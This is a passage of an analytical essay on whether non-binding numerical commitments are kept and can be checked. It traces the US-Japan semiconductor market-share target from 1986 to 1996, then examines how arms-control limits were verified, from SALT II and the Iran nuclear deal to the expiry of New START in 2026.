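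US negotiators found it awkward to name a figure, but Irwin reports that officials had discussed one from the start. On May 28, 1986, in Tokyo, the US Trade Representative, Clayton Yeutter, asked Japan's trade minister for a 20 percent share. Irwin's account corrects that of Clyde Prestowitz, who dealt with Japan at the Commerce Department. Prestowitz recalled that free-trade principles kept negotiators from ever asking for a share, and that they could only stammer when the Japanese asked how much more access they wanted.

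A secret letter allowed both governments to deny that they had divided up a market between them. Prestowitz also thought that the Japanese government liked such letters because it could make a concession and publicly deny it. The Financial Times published part of the letter before the talks ended, but Yeutter's office still withheld it from other American agencies, which grew suspicious of what the office had promised and obtained.

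The letter's secrecy worsened the dispute over its meaning. Japan could publicly deny guaranteeing anything, and the United States, which held Japan to a guarantee, could not produce the text.

By 1991, the American view that Japan had committed to the 20 percent share had grown firmer. The Senate Finance Committee's *Renewal of the United States-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (1991) records a hearing held that March, when the foreign share was about 13 percent. Senator Max Baucus said that Japan had failed to live up to its commitments. Senator Charles Grassley calculated that "roughly two-thirds of the agreement has been met", treating the share as an obligation that Japan had partly met. Senator John Danforth said the next text had to be tight enough that nobody could argue over whether a side letter was an agreement.

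The industry's witnesses were more careful. Jerry Junkins, the head of the chip maker Texas Instruments, called 20 percent a benchmark. Rod Canion, the head of the computer maker Compaq, spoke of "the commitment made by Japan to secure a 20-percent market share" but said in the next sentence that this was not a guarantee. A Japanese official would probably have found it hard to tell from Canion's statement what Japan was expected to do.

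### The tariffs of April 1987

The United States acted before the five years had passed. In January 1987 the administration gave Japan 60 days to show that it was carrying out the agreement. On April 17 President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million a year of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The administration attributed $135 million of that amount to continued dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress in the foreign share.

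The administration punished slow progress toward the 20 percent target, which Japan could not yet have missed because more than four years remained. The foreign share had been 8.5 percent just before the agreement and 8.6 percent in the second half of 1986. A straight-line rise from 8.5 to 20 percent over five years would have brought it to about 10.2 percent in the first quarter of 1987. The actual share was 9.0 percent, and even that small rise became known only after officials had begun preparing the tariffs.

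Within eight months of the signing, the United States was penalizing Japan for falling about one percentage point behind schedule, although Japan had only acknowledged the American chip industry's hope for 1991. The Americans could cite some support in the public agreement, which said that both governments expected improvement to be "gradual and steady". Even so, the penalty is the strongest evidence for the view that soft wording does not restrain a stronger party.

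The tariffs seem to have worked, partly because they gave MITI more influence over Japanese firms. Irwin cites reports that some MITI officials were secretly pleased by the tariffs because they showed firms why they should listen to the ministry. Junkins told the senators that little had changed before the tariffs and that they made a difference in the early stages, though he was unsure whether the reason was economic or political.

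The economic penalty was small. Bartl reports that each percentage point of the Japanese market was worth about $200 million in sales, so the seven-point shortfall in early 1991 was worth about $1.4 billion a year, while the tariffs still in force covered $165 million of goods. Danforth suspected that Japan was willing to pay. The administration lifted the dumping part of the tariffs during 1987 but kept the market-access part for four years, although the share was rising for much of that time. Baucus wanted to keep it until the share reached 20 percent, but the administration conceded it in the negotiations over the 1991 text.

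### Thirteen percent or nineteen

While the two governments negotiated that text, they disagreed about how close Japan was to the 20 percent target. For the last quarter of 1990, the American count was 13.2 percent and the Japanese count was 19.0 percent, according to Tech Monitor. The gap had been much smaller in 1986, when the two figures were 8.6 and 10.3 percent, according to a project summary in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research.

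The industry collected its data from sellers, while MITI surveyed 60 Japanese companies that used chips. IBM was probably the largest chip producer in the world at the time, but it made chips only for its own machines, so they appeared in MITI's data but not in the industry's.

A small number of such chips could have produced the gap. Suppose sellers report sales worth 100 units in Japan, of which 13.2 are foreign. Adding 7 units of chips that foreign firms made for their own use brings the foreign total to 20.2 out of 107, or 18.9 percent. MITI's choice of companies may also have raised its figure, if the survey left out subcontractors that bought fewer foreign chips.

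The American method was the better test of whether Japanese firms were buying from foreigners, because it excluded the chips IBM bought from itself. But anyone who excludes those should also exclude the chips that Japanese firms made for themselves, which nobody else could have sold them. KAKEN estimates these at 26 percent of Japanese chip shipments in the late 1980s.

Irwin reports that, by the SIA's own numbers, foreign firms would already have had nearly 20 percent of the market in 1985 if the SIA had left out in-house production. That seems too high, because in-house production was a quarter of the market, and removing it raises an 11 percent share to only about 15 percent. Even so, changing the base would have closed a good part of the gap to the target without any increase in Japanese purchases of foreign chips.

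The joint data checks and separate formulas of the 1991 arrangement narrowed the dispute but did not end it. For the third quarter of 1991, the American formula gave 14.3 percent and the Japanese formula gave 16.2 percent. The gap had shrunk from 5.8 percentage points to 1.9, and both governments now knew which kinds of chip accounted for the remaining difference.

A two-point gap could still matter near the target. If the gap stayed the same, a share of 18 percent by the American formula would have been about 20 percent by the Japanese one.

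### Past 20 percent

The share hardly moved in the months after the signing. In March 1992 the SIA warned that the agreement was close to failure and called for immediate action. To almost everyone's surprise, the share reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992, when the deadline fell.

| Period | Foreign share of the Japanese chip market | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 1986 | 8.5% | Last quarter before the agreement |
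| First quarter of 1987 | 9.0% | United States prepares tariffs |
| Third quarter of 1989 | 13.6% | Two years left of the original five |
| First quarter of 1991 | 13.4% | Talks on a new agreement |
| Fourth quarter of 1991 | 14.4% | First months under the new formulas |
| Fourth quarter of 1992 | 20.2% | Deadline |
| Mid-1993 | About 18% | United States asks for emergency talks |
| Third quarter of 1995 | 27% | United States seeks renewal |

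The figures before and after mid-1991 come from different formulas, so small differences between them mean little.

The SIA had written in 1990 that once the share reached 20 percent, it would float to whatever level competition produced, without further targets. After the 20.2 percent figure came out, a spokesman for Texas Instruments said the industry would be happier with less government involvement. But the SIA quickly made clear it was not giving up on market-share targets, and some in the industry suggested a higher target.

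When the share fell back to about 18 percent in 1993, Mickey Kantor, the new US Trade Representative, asked for emergency consultations. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Pact Now a Symbol of Mistrust* reported that he wanted to make sure Japan lived up to its "commitment". But the two governments had agreed in writing that the 20 percent was not a floor, so the target did not rule out a fall below 20 percent after the share had reached it.

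Kantor's complaint shows that the disclaimer had little effect on what American officials said. Irwin concludes that both the industry and the Trade Representative's office treated the share as guaranteed while denying that it was. One MITI official told the Wall Street Journal that the more the Americans focused on the decline, the more certain the ministry became that it would never negotiate another such arrangement.

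### Why the share rose

If the share would have risen to 20 percent anyway, the target caused Japan a good deal of trouble for no benefit. The Japanese government came close to saying that it would have. *Cable No. 1468, Ambassador Kuriyama to the Foreign Minister* (Kuriyama 1994) reports what Prime Minister Morihiro Hosokawa told President Clinton in February 1994. Hosokawa argued that Japan specialized in memory chips and the United States in microprocessors, which Japanese manufacturers needed. On this account, the share rose because of that specialization. Clinton agreed that it would be wrong to credit the target alone.

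Sales data for individual products up to 1992, collected by the economists Fred Bergsten and Marcus Noland, largely fail to support either version of Hosokawa's explanation that Irwin considers. One version is that Japanese demand shifted toward the kinds of chip Americans made best, and the other is that new products such as Intel's 486 processor drove the increase. Parsons (1999), in *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry*, reports a similar finding by the economist Kenneth Flamm, who attributed most of the gain to real market penetration rather than a shift toward American processors. Parsons is more cautious and thinks it hard to separate the effects of government intervention from those of changing market conditions.

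The weak Japanese economy may also have raised the foreign share, since foreign firms gain share if the market shrinks while their own sales hold up. But to explain the whole rise from 14.4 to 20.2 percent during 1992, the market would have had to shrink by 29 percent in a year. In Parsons's figures for the main Japanese producers, the combined chip output of NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu fell by less than 2 percent between 1991 and 1992. Output includes exports, so it is only a rough guide to the home market, but such a small fall makes a 29 percent contraction unlikely.

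Pressure fits the timing better. The American share had been flat for a decade before 1986, and the foreign share began to climb after the tariffs. It then stalled, jumped by almost six points in the year before the deadline, and slipped back a few months later, roughly as one would expect if Japanese firms had brought purchases forward to meet the deadline. MITI was surveying firms about their purchasing plans, and Irwin thinks this pressure, together with a larger American presence in Japan, probably accounts for the gradual increase. In her book *Who's Bashing Whom?* (1992), Laura Tyson, who became Clinton's chief economic adviser in 1993, also credited the agreement with opening the market.

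Junkins told the senators that a number helped because people in companies and countries tend to do "what you 'inspect' and not always what you 'expect.'" He also thought the level mattered. Below about 20 percent, Japanese firms would mostly be buying standard parts, which they could stop buying at any time. A higher share would require them to design American chips into their products, and those sales would last.

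The later rise to 27 percent was probably due more to better products. The combined output of the four Japanese producers grew by 56 percent between 1992 and 1995, so the market was very likely growing as foreign firms gained share. *Let the Chips Fall Where They May*, a February 1996 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, noted that American microprocessors had nearly 90 percent of the market in personal computers. It added that Korean and Taiwanese chip makers had more than doubled their share in Japan in a single year. Their sales also counted toward the foreign share.

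### "Objective criteria" and "numerical targets"

The Clinton administration wanted to use the chip agreement's approach more widely. In July 1993 the United States and Japan agreed on a framework for trade talks on government procurement, insurance, cars and other matters. They agreed to judge progress by "objective criteria", but spent the next year arguing about what the phrase meant.

At their summit on February 11, 1994, Clinton and Hosokawa announced that they had failed to agree in any of the four areas under negotiation. The White House's *Press Conference by the President and Prime Minister Hosokawa* (1994) records each leader's explanation. Clinton said he did not want Japan to commit to a volume of imports by a given date, but wanted to consider import levels together with the exchange rate, demand in Japan, the price and quality of American goods, and how hard American companies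 had tried. Hosokawa replied that he did not want numerical targets to take on a life of their own and "turn into another semiconductor case".

Clinton's proposal dropped much of what had made the chip target checkable. Suppose imports of some product rise from 10 to 12 percent of the Japanese market in a year when a stronger yen has made them cheaper and Japanese demand has fallen. Without a rule for weighing these facts against one another, nobody can say whether Japan has passed. An unweighted list of indicators protects Japan from automatic punishment, but it also lets the stronger party decide what counts as progress.

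Clinton said Japan's negotiators probably feared that any number, even one among many criteria, would one day become the only basis for trade sanctions. He denied any such intention, but called this "the core of our disagreement". He conceded that Hosokawa's criticism would be right if the United States were asking for another semiconductor agreement.

Their private conversation was similar. According to the Japanese record, Vice President Al Gore insisted that the United States was not seeking numerical targets like those for chips. Foreign Minister Tsutomu Hata answered that the government's intentions did not matter much, because once a number exists, industry, the press and the public treat it as a target. He said this had already happened. Hata's argument is about how people use numbers, so no disclaimer could have answered it.

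Clinton's best argument was that about 30 trade agreements in ten years had dealt with procedures and achieved little. Hosokawa countered that such agreements could work, citing a 1980 agreement on purchases by NTT, the Japanese telephone company. NTT's foreign procurement had risen from $17 million to $780 million by 1992, though the percentage increase looks so large partly because NTT had bought almost nothing abroad at first.

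The talks on government procurement broke down again at the end of July 1994 over the same wording. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Japan Trade Talks Collapse on Eve of Deadline*, Japan feared it would face tariffs if it missed the numbers, and the United States began a 60-day countdown to sanctions. The two governments settled on October 1, as the deadline expired. They agreed to review the value and share of foreign purchases but set no level for Japan to reach.

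### Cars without a promise, chips without a number

In the car dispute of 1995, Japan's trade minister, Ryutaro Hashimoto, still refused to extend numerical targets from chips to cars, even under the threat of tariffs on Japanese luxury models. Japan also took a complaint about the threatened tariffs to the World Trade Organization, which had opened that January.

The June settlement contained numbers, but Japan did not agree to any of them. Japanese car makers announced their own plans for production and purchasing. The American government then published an estimate that these plans would add nearly $9 billion to purchases of American parts within three years. Hashimoto said in the joint announcement that his government had taken no part in the calculation, which was beyond its responsibility.

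Japan distanced itself further from the figure in the car settlement than it had in the 1991 chip text. In the chip text, it had recognized a figure and said it could be realized before denying three meanings of it, but in the car settlement it did not recognize the figure at all. The Americans could still measure purchases of parts and complain if they fell short, but they would have been comparing them with their own forecast.

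The chip agreement was due to expire in July 1996, and Washington wanted to renew it. By then the agreed formulas were working in Japan's favor. Washington could not easily argue that the market was closed when foreign firms had 27 percent of it, and asking for a higher target would have confirmed Japanese fears that 20 percent was only the beginning. In August 1996 the two governments reached an accord that contained no market share target. Industry associations would still collect market data and discuss it in a new council of chip makers, which could later admit firms from other countries.

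### Before and after the disclaimer

With the 1987 tariffs, the United States enforced a figure that Japan had acknowledged only in weak verbs. The side letter had no disclaimer, so the tariffs are not evidence that the United States ignored one. After the disclaimer appeared in 1991, American officials still spoke of a commitment, but when the share fell below 20 percent they asked for talks and imposed no tariffs over it.

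The disclaimer may have contributed to that, but the two situations also differed in other ways. In 1987 the share was 9 percent and had barely moved, while in 1993 it was about 18 percent and had recently been above 20. By then American chip makers were also recovering, and their customers in the computer industry had organized to protect themselves from the side effects of trade disputes. Two episodes are too few to show how much the three denials mattered.

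A dispute with South Korea suggests that a commitment's political force depended more on what the industry wanted than on the wording. In January 1993, facing duties on its memory chips, South Korea proposed an agreement committing it to "demonstrable and measurable results" in buying American chips. The proposal was firmer than anything Japan had signed. Micron, the American firm that had brought the dumping complaint, preferred the duties, and the US government did not pursue the offer.

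The agreed formulas had a clearer effect than the disclaimer. Until 1991 the Japanese government could answer every American complaint with its own, much higher figure. After that, the two governments' figures were close enough that neither could easily dismiss a result it disliked. This strengthened Kantor's complaint in 1993, when the share had fallen, and Japan's case against renewal in 1996, when the share had passed the target by seven percentage points.

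## Can a non-binding limit be inspected? The arms-control record

Japan and the United States could check the chip share from sales reports, without sending anyone into a factory. Checking a weapons limit usually requires a government to let foreigners into some of its most secret sites, and skeptics doubt that a government would do this for a limit it has no duty to keep. Iran allowed such access from 2016, under a nuclear deal that the US government called a political commitment. Other non-binding weapons limits since the 1970s were checked less strictly or not at all.

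### The figures in the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran concluded the deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The main ones, from the text of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), were:

| Subject | Figure | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Up to 3.67 percent | 15 years |
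| Uranium stockpile | Under 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | 5,060 of the IR-1 type at the Natanz plant | 10 years |
| Heavy water, which some reactors need and which can help make plutonium | Needs "estimated" at 130 tonnes, falling to 90 once a rebuilt reactor was running | 15 years for exporting any excess |

Power reactors commonly use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while a bomb needs about 90 percent.

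The stockpile limit is 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. It excludes finished reactor fuel from Russia. Since 300 kg of the gas contains only about 203 kg of uranium, an outsider who compared a report in kilograms of uranium with the 300 kg limit could miss a large excess.

The wording differs from the chip agreement's. Iran "will keep" its stockpile under 300 kg, which sounds like a promise, but the sentence introducing all these commitments calls them "voluntary measures". *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment* (Weybrecht, 2015) quotes a letter from the US State Department to Mike Pompeo, a congressman who had asked why the deal carried no signatures. The department answered that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. It expected the deal's success to depend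 on verification and the US ability to restore sanctions, rather than on legal force.

### Where the inspectors' access came from

The inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Iran was legally required to give them part of the access they had. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to have a safeguards agreement with the agency, and Iran's dated from 1974. It lets inspectors check the nuclear material that Iran declares. The Additional Protocol gives them access to more places, often at short notice. Iran had signed the protocol in 2003 but had not ratified it, and in the deal it agreed to apply the protocol provisionally.

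Other access depended on the deal alone. The agency could monitor Iran's production of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its stock of centrifuge rotors for 20. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, Iran and the agency had 14 days to settle the matter. If they failed, a commission of the deal's participants had seven days to decide, and Iran had three more days to comply. A decision needed at least five of the commission's eight votes. The United States and its European partners held five, so they could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

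The UN Security Council (2015) endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, urged its full implementation and asked the IAEA to verify it. The Council also recalled that states must carry out its decisions, but "endorses" and "urges" are weak verbs for creating a duty. Weybrecht describes the resolution as binding but the deal itself as non-binding.

Breaching a non-binding limit in the Iran deal could lead to legally binding UN sanctions in about 65 days. A participant that thought Iran was breaking the deal could take its complaint through several bodies, which had 35 days in total unless the participants agreed to an extension. It could then notify the Security Council. The old UN sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally use its veto to block new sanctions, but here it could restore the old ones by vetoing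 that resolution.

### A tenth of a tonne too much

The IAEA reported regularly on each limit, and its heavy-water reports show how precise the checking was. On November 8, 2016, inspectors verified 130.1 tonnes, which exceeded the limit by 0.1 tonnes, or less than 0.1 percent (IAEA, 2016). Another IAEA (2016) report gives the plant's design capacity as 16 tonnes a year, so Iran could produce that excess in about two days.

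Iran told the agency the next day that it was preparing to send 5 tonnes of heavy water abroad, and on November 12 it added 6 more. Inspectors sealed all 11 tonnes within a day. Iran then shipped them to Oman, bringing Iran's stock back below 130 tonnes. Amano (2016) pointed out in *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Introductory Statement to IAEA Board of Governors* that this was the second time Iran had exceeded the limit since the deal took effect. Iran had also resolved the first excess, in February, by exporting heavy water.

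It is unclear whether Iran had broken the deal. The text only estimates Iran's needs at 130 tonnes of heavy water and says that Iran will make any excess available for export. On a literal reading, Iran could hold 131 tonnes while it looked for a buyer. Murphy (2016), in *Iran once again exceeds a nuclear deal limit*, called 130 tonnes a "soft limit". The Institute for Science and International Security, in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fourth Iran Deal Report* (2016), treated it as a cap and objected that Iran had kept producing heavy water after learning it had reached the cap.

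The participants didn't need to settle that argument, because Iran exported the excess. Even the softest of the four figures worked much like a ceiling, probably because inspectors measured the stock and Iran still wanted sanctions relief.

### The American withdrawal and after

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on May 8, 2018, and restored American sanctions. The next day, the IAEA's head said that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. That month the agency reported that Iran had about 124 kg of low-enriched uranium, well under the limit of about 203 kg. The inspections had worked, but they couldn't stop a government that disliked the deal's terms from leaving. Trump objected, among other things, that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles.

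Iran stayed within its main limits for about a year and then broke them in steps, most of which it announced. It exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019, and in January 2020 it renounced the limit on centrifuges. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. Inspectors confirmed the changes, so outsiders could measure the breaches about as well as they had measured compliance.

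In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring it had accepted in the nuclear deal, but it did not end its older safeguards agreement. Inspectors could still measure enriched uranium at declared plants, but they gradually lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. The access with the firmer legal basis lasted longer, which suggests that a legal duty to admit inspectors helps even when the limit itself is not legally binding.

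That duty also did not guarantee inspections. In June 2025, when the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, though the safeguards agreement was still in force. After that, inspectors could no longer verify the enriched uranium stockpile either.

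On August 28, 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Security Council that Iran was in significant breach of the nuclear deal. The Council did not vote to keep the sanctions lifted, so they returned a month later. China, Russia and Iran called this step legally void. On October 18, ten years after the deal took effect, Iran declared that the deal's restrictions had ended.

### Would a treaty have lasted longer?

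Weybrecht pointed out in 2015 that the next president would be legally free to repudiate the Iran deal. President Obama had lifted sanctions by using his legal power to waive them, and a later president could stop waiving them. A treaty might have required some months' notice of withdrawal and could have given Iran a stronger legal claim.

Probably neither would have saved the deal. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, each time after giving six months' notice. Iran did bring a legal claim in 2018, under a 1955 friendship treaty. That October, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to let through food, medicine and some aircraft parts. The United States announced the same day that it would end the 1955 treaty.

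A treaty needs 67 votes in the US Senate, but in September 2015 only 42 senators voted to protect the Iran nuclear deal from a resolution rejecting it. A deal that could win 67 votes would probably have been safer under the next president, but mainly because of its broader support rather than its legal status. In 2015, the realistic alternative to the political commitment was no agreement or a different one.

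### SALT II and the Backfire bomber

In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. It would have capped each side's missile launchers and heavy bombers at a combined 2,400, and later 2,250. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the treaty never entered into force. Each government nevertheless said it would act consistently with the treaty as long as the other did.

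The two sides could check this without inspectors, because satellites can photograph missile silos, submarines in port and bombers. Satellites can't see how many warheads are inside a missile, so the negotiators agreed on a counting rule. If either side had tested a type of missile with several separately aimed warheads, every launcher for that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher. Because the silos at two sites in Ukraine looked alike, the Soviet Union also agreed to count them all this way, though some contained single-warhead missiles. The rule overstated the number of multiple-warhead launchers, but both sides could apply it from photographs.

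In 1985 President Reagan had an older missile submarine dismantled so that a new one would not take the United States above SALT II's limit of 1,200 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. The Soviet record was mixed. The Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers when it signed and would have had to remove 254 to meet the later overall cap. It never made that cut, which the treaty would have required only once in force. Both sides therefore followed the limits on adding weapons more closely than the Soviet Union followed the requirement to reduce its total.

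In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be guided by the SALT II limits, citing Soviet violations. That November the Air Force put into service a bomber with cruise missiles that took the United States over the treaty's limit. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985, so the two governments had kept to most of its limits for about its intended term.

A statement made alongside SALT II had a weaker result. The United States worried that the Soviet Backfire bomber, which the treaty left out, could reach American territory. In June 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave President Carter a written statement that the bomber's production rate would not rise above its current level. The statement contained no number, and Brezhnev confirmed only orally that the rate was 30 a year. The Americans had no right to visit the factory.

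In 1985 the US government judged that the Soviet Union had built slightly more than 30 Backfire bombers a year until 1984 and slightly fewer after that, but it acknowledged that the data were ambiguous. Analysts can count silos in satellite images because silos stay in place for years, but estimating a factory's yearly output to within one or two aircraft is much harder. The government could have detected a doubling of production with confidence, but not one extra bomber a year.

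### Cruise missiles at sea

In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, a binding treaty with detailed inspections of long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. They left out sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles. Instead, each country made a politically binding declaration that it would deploy no more than 880 of them with a range above 600 km, and promised to announce its planned maximum every year.

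The declarations included no inspections. The United States did not want Soviet inspectors aboard its ships and submarines, and its policy was to neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons. Nuclear and conventional versions of the American Tomahawk missile looked alike from the outside.

American and Soviet scientists had already tested a way around that problem in July 1989, when they measured radiation from a nuclear cruise missile aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. A detector on the launch tube picked up gamma rays characteristic of weapons material. The test showed that inspectors could have identified at least some nuclear missiles without opening the tube. The main obstacle was getting permission to inspect, though detecting shielded missiles or searching a whole fleet would have been harder.

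The limit of 880 was also higher than the 758 nuclear Tomahawks the US Navy had planned to buy, so it would not have forced the Navy to cancel any. Two months after the declarations, President George H. W. Bush announced that the Navy would take all its tactical nuclear weapons, including these missiles, off its ships and attack submarines. Deployments fell to zero for other reasons, so the limit is poor evidence for either side of the argument about non-binding figures.

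### The presidential initiatives of 1991 and 1992

Bush's announcement was the first of several that the two governments made without negotiating a text. The failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 had raised fears that nuclear weapons might fall into the wrong hands, and a treaty would have taken too long. On September 27 Bush promised to withdraw and destroy all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 2,100 warheads. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar promises eight days later. Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

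These promises brought fast results, at least on the American side. In July 1992 Bush announced that the United States had completed its withdrawals. Withdrawal is easier to observe than destruction. Outsiders could see that a missile unit had left Germany, but nobody had a right to watch the warheads being taken apart.

Some of Yeltsin's figures were impossible to check. He promised to eliminate a third of Russia's sea-based tactical warheads and half of its warheads for anti-aircraft missiles, but Russia did not publish the totals. A third of the sea-based warheads would be 1,000 if Russia had 3,000, or 1,500 if it had 4,500. Even if outsiders had counted 1,000 destroyed warheads, they would not have known whether Russia had kept its promise.

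In 2000, Russia told a conference of Non-Proliferation Treaty members that it had destroyed a third of its sea-based tactical warheads and was close to finishing other parts of the program. In 2004, a senior State Department official doubted that Russia had kept all its promises. Neither government could show outsiders evidence that would settle the matter. The initiatives probably removed thousands of weapons from service sooner than a treaty would have, but it is still uncertain how many warheads Russia destroyed.

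### Troop ceilings in Europe

Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the legally binding Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 1990, which limited tanks, artillery and other equipment. In July 1992 they added an agreement known as CFE-1A, which set politically binding ceilings on land-based military personnel. The ceilings included 1,450,000 for Russia in the part of its territory that the treaty covered, 345,000 for Germany, and 250,000 for American forces in Europe.

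Governments exchanged personnel figures each year, and the inspectors who visited bases to count tanks under the CFE Treaty could compare those figures with what they were told on site. An exact check would still have been difficult, because soldiers are harder to count than tanks: they move around, go on leave and finish their service.

The ceilings took effect in late 1995, and armies were generally well below them. The United States had only about 100,000 personnel in Europe by the mid-1990s, less than half its ceiling. Each country had proposed its own figure, and most were already cutting their armies to save money after the Cold War. This fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that states often agree to what they would have done anyway.

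CFE-1A shows that inspectors can check a non-binding figure while enforcing a related binding one. But checks on its troop ceilings depended on the CFE Treaty, which limited equipment. When Russia stopped taking part in that treaty in 2007, it stopped accepting the treaty's inspections, so other governments could no longer use them to check Russian troop numbers.

### A binding treaty without its own inspections

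The Moscow Treaty of May 2002 shows that a limit can be legally binding without providing for inspections. Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed that each country would have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic nuclear warheads by December 31, 2012. Only the upper end of that range restricted either country. The treaty was also due to expire on the same day, so it would have allowed either country to exceed 2,200 on January 1, 2013.

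The Moscow Treaty did not define a strategic warhead or provide for inspections. Inspections under the START treaty continued until December 2009, but they used different counting rules. For example, if a submarine had 24 missiles and START counted each as carrying eight warheads, the submarine's total under START was 192, even if the navy had loaded only four on each missile, for a true total of 96. The inspections could therefore show that the navy had no more than 192 warheads on board, but not whether it was meeting the lower Moscow limit.

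The United States announced that it had 2,126 warheads in May 2009, but Russia published no comparable count. The best confirmation came from New START, which replaced the Moscow Treaty in February 2011. In the first exchange of data, the United States declared 1,800 deployed warheads and Russia 1,537. Those totals use a different counting rule, but they suggest that both countries had kept to the Moscow limit. Outsiders could check Iran's non-binding heavy-water figure in 2016 better than they could check Russia's warheads during most of the time the binding Moscow Treaty was in force.

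### How New START was checked

According to Knox's *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026), New START was the eighth formal US–Soviet or US–Russian agreement since 1972 to limit strategic nuclear forces, and the last in force. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers and bombers in total. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* explains that each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, even if it could carry many more.

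Inspectors could visit up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, they chose a missile, and the host removed enough of its front end for them to count the warheads, which stayed covered to protect their design. The two countries also notified each other whenever they moved a weapon under the treaty. Michigan Public (2026) reported that they exchanged more than 25,000 of these notifications in 15 years.

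The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In early 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States then withheld its own. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, which were still legally binding, but for the treaty's last three years both governments relied on satellites and other intelligence to check them.

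The US State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits in those years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026). The department's report for 2024 judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. The United States could rule out a large excess but not a small one, which is about as precise as a warhead count gets without inspections.

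### The offer to keep the limits

In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep observing New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. He offered no verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called the proposal a good idea, but the United States never formally answered it. On the day the treaty expired, Trump wrote that experts should work on a new and better treaty instead. Officials had reportedly met in Abu Dhabi that week and discussed an informal six-month understanding. Russia confirmed the talks, but American officials did not.

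Some American objections concerned trust. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who pointed out that Russia had stopped implementing New START in 2023. Russia had stopped sending data under a binding treaty and was now asking the United States to accept its word without one. The Trump administration also wanted limits on China's growing arsenal and on Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover.

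Supporters of the offer expected only modest benefits. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* quotes Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms-control negotiator, who called an informal arrangement largely symbolic without inspections but thought it could make the next few years slightly more predictable. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations on New START, gave senators a more practical reason to accept, warning that if the United States started adding warheads, Russia could add them faster.

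Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on February 11 that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The United States made no such promise. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries were not discussing the matter and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Even if Lavrov's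 promise still holds, the year Putin proposed will end in February 2027.

### What outsiders can still see

The United States and Russia can still count many of each other's silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't see how many warheads most missiles carry, and both could add more warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could raise the number on its land-based missiles from 400 to at most 800, and could realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines. Russia could add about 400 on land-based missiles and 200 to 300 on submarines.

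Most of these changes would take time. Loading the American submarines would take many months because each would have to return to port, and the other side might notice. Bombers are the exception because crews could load hundreds of weapons from stores at their bases within days or weeks.

Launchers can also raise doubts about verification. To meet New START's limits, the US Navy sealed four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines. TWZ's *What the sunset of key U.S.-Russia nuclear deal could mean* notes that even under the treaty, Russian officials had doubted whether they could regularly verify that the tubes stayed sealed. In July 2025 Congress approved $62 million for reopening tubes after March 1, 2026, though the Federation of American Scientists expects the work to take at least several months, and possibly years.

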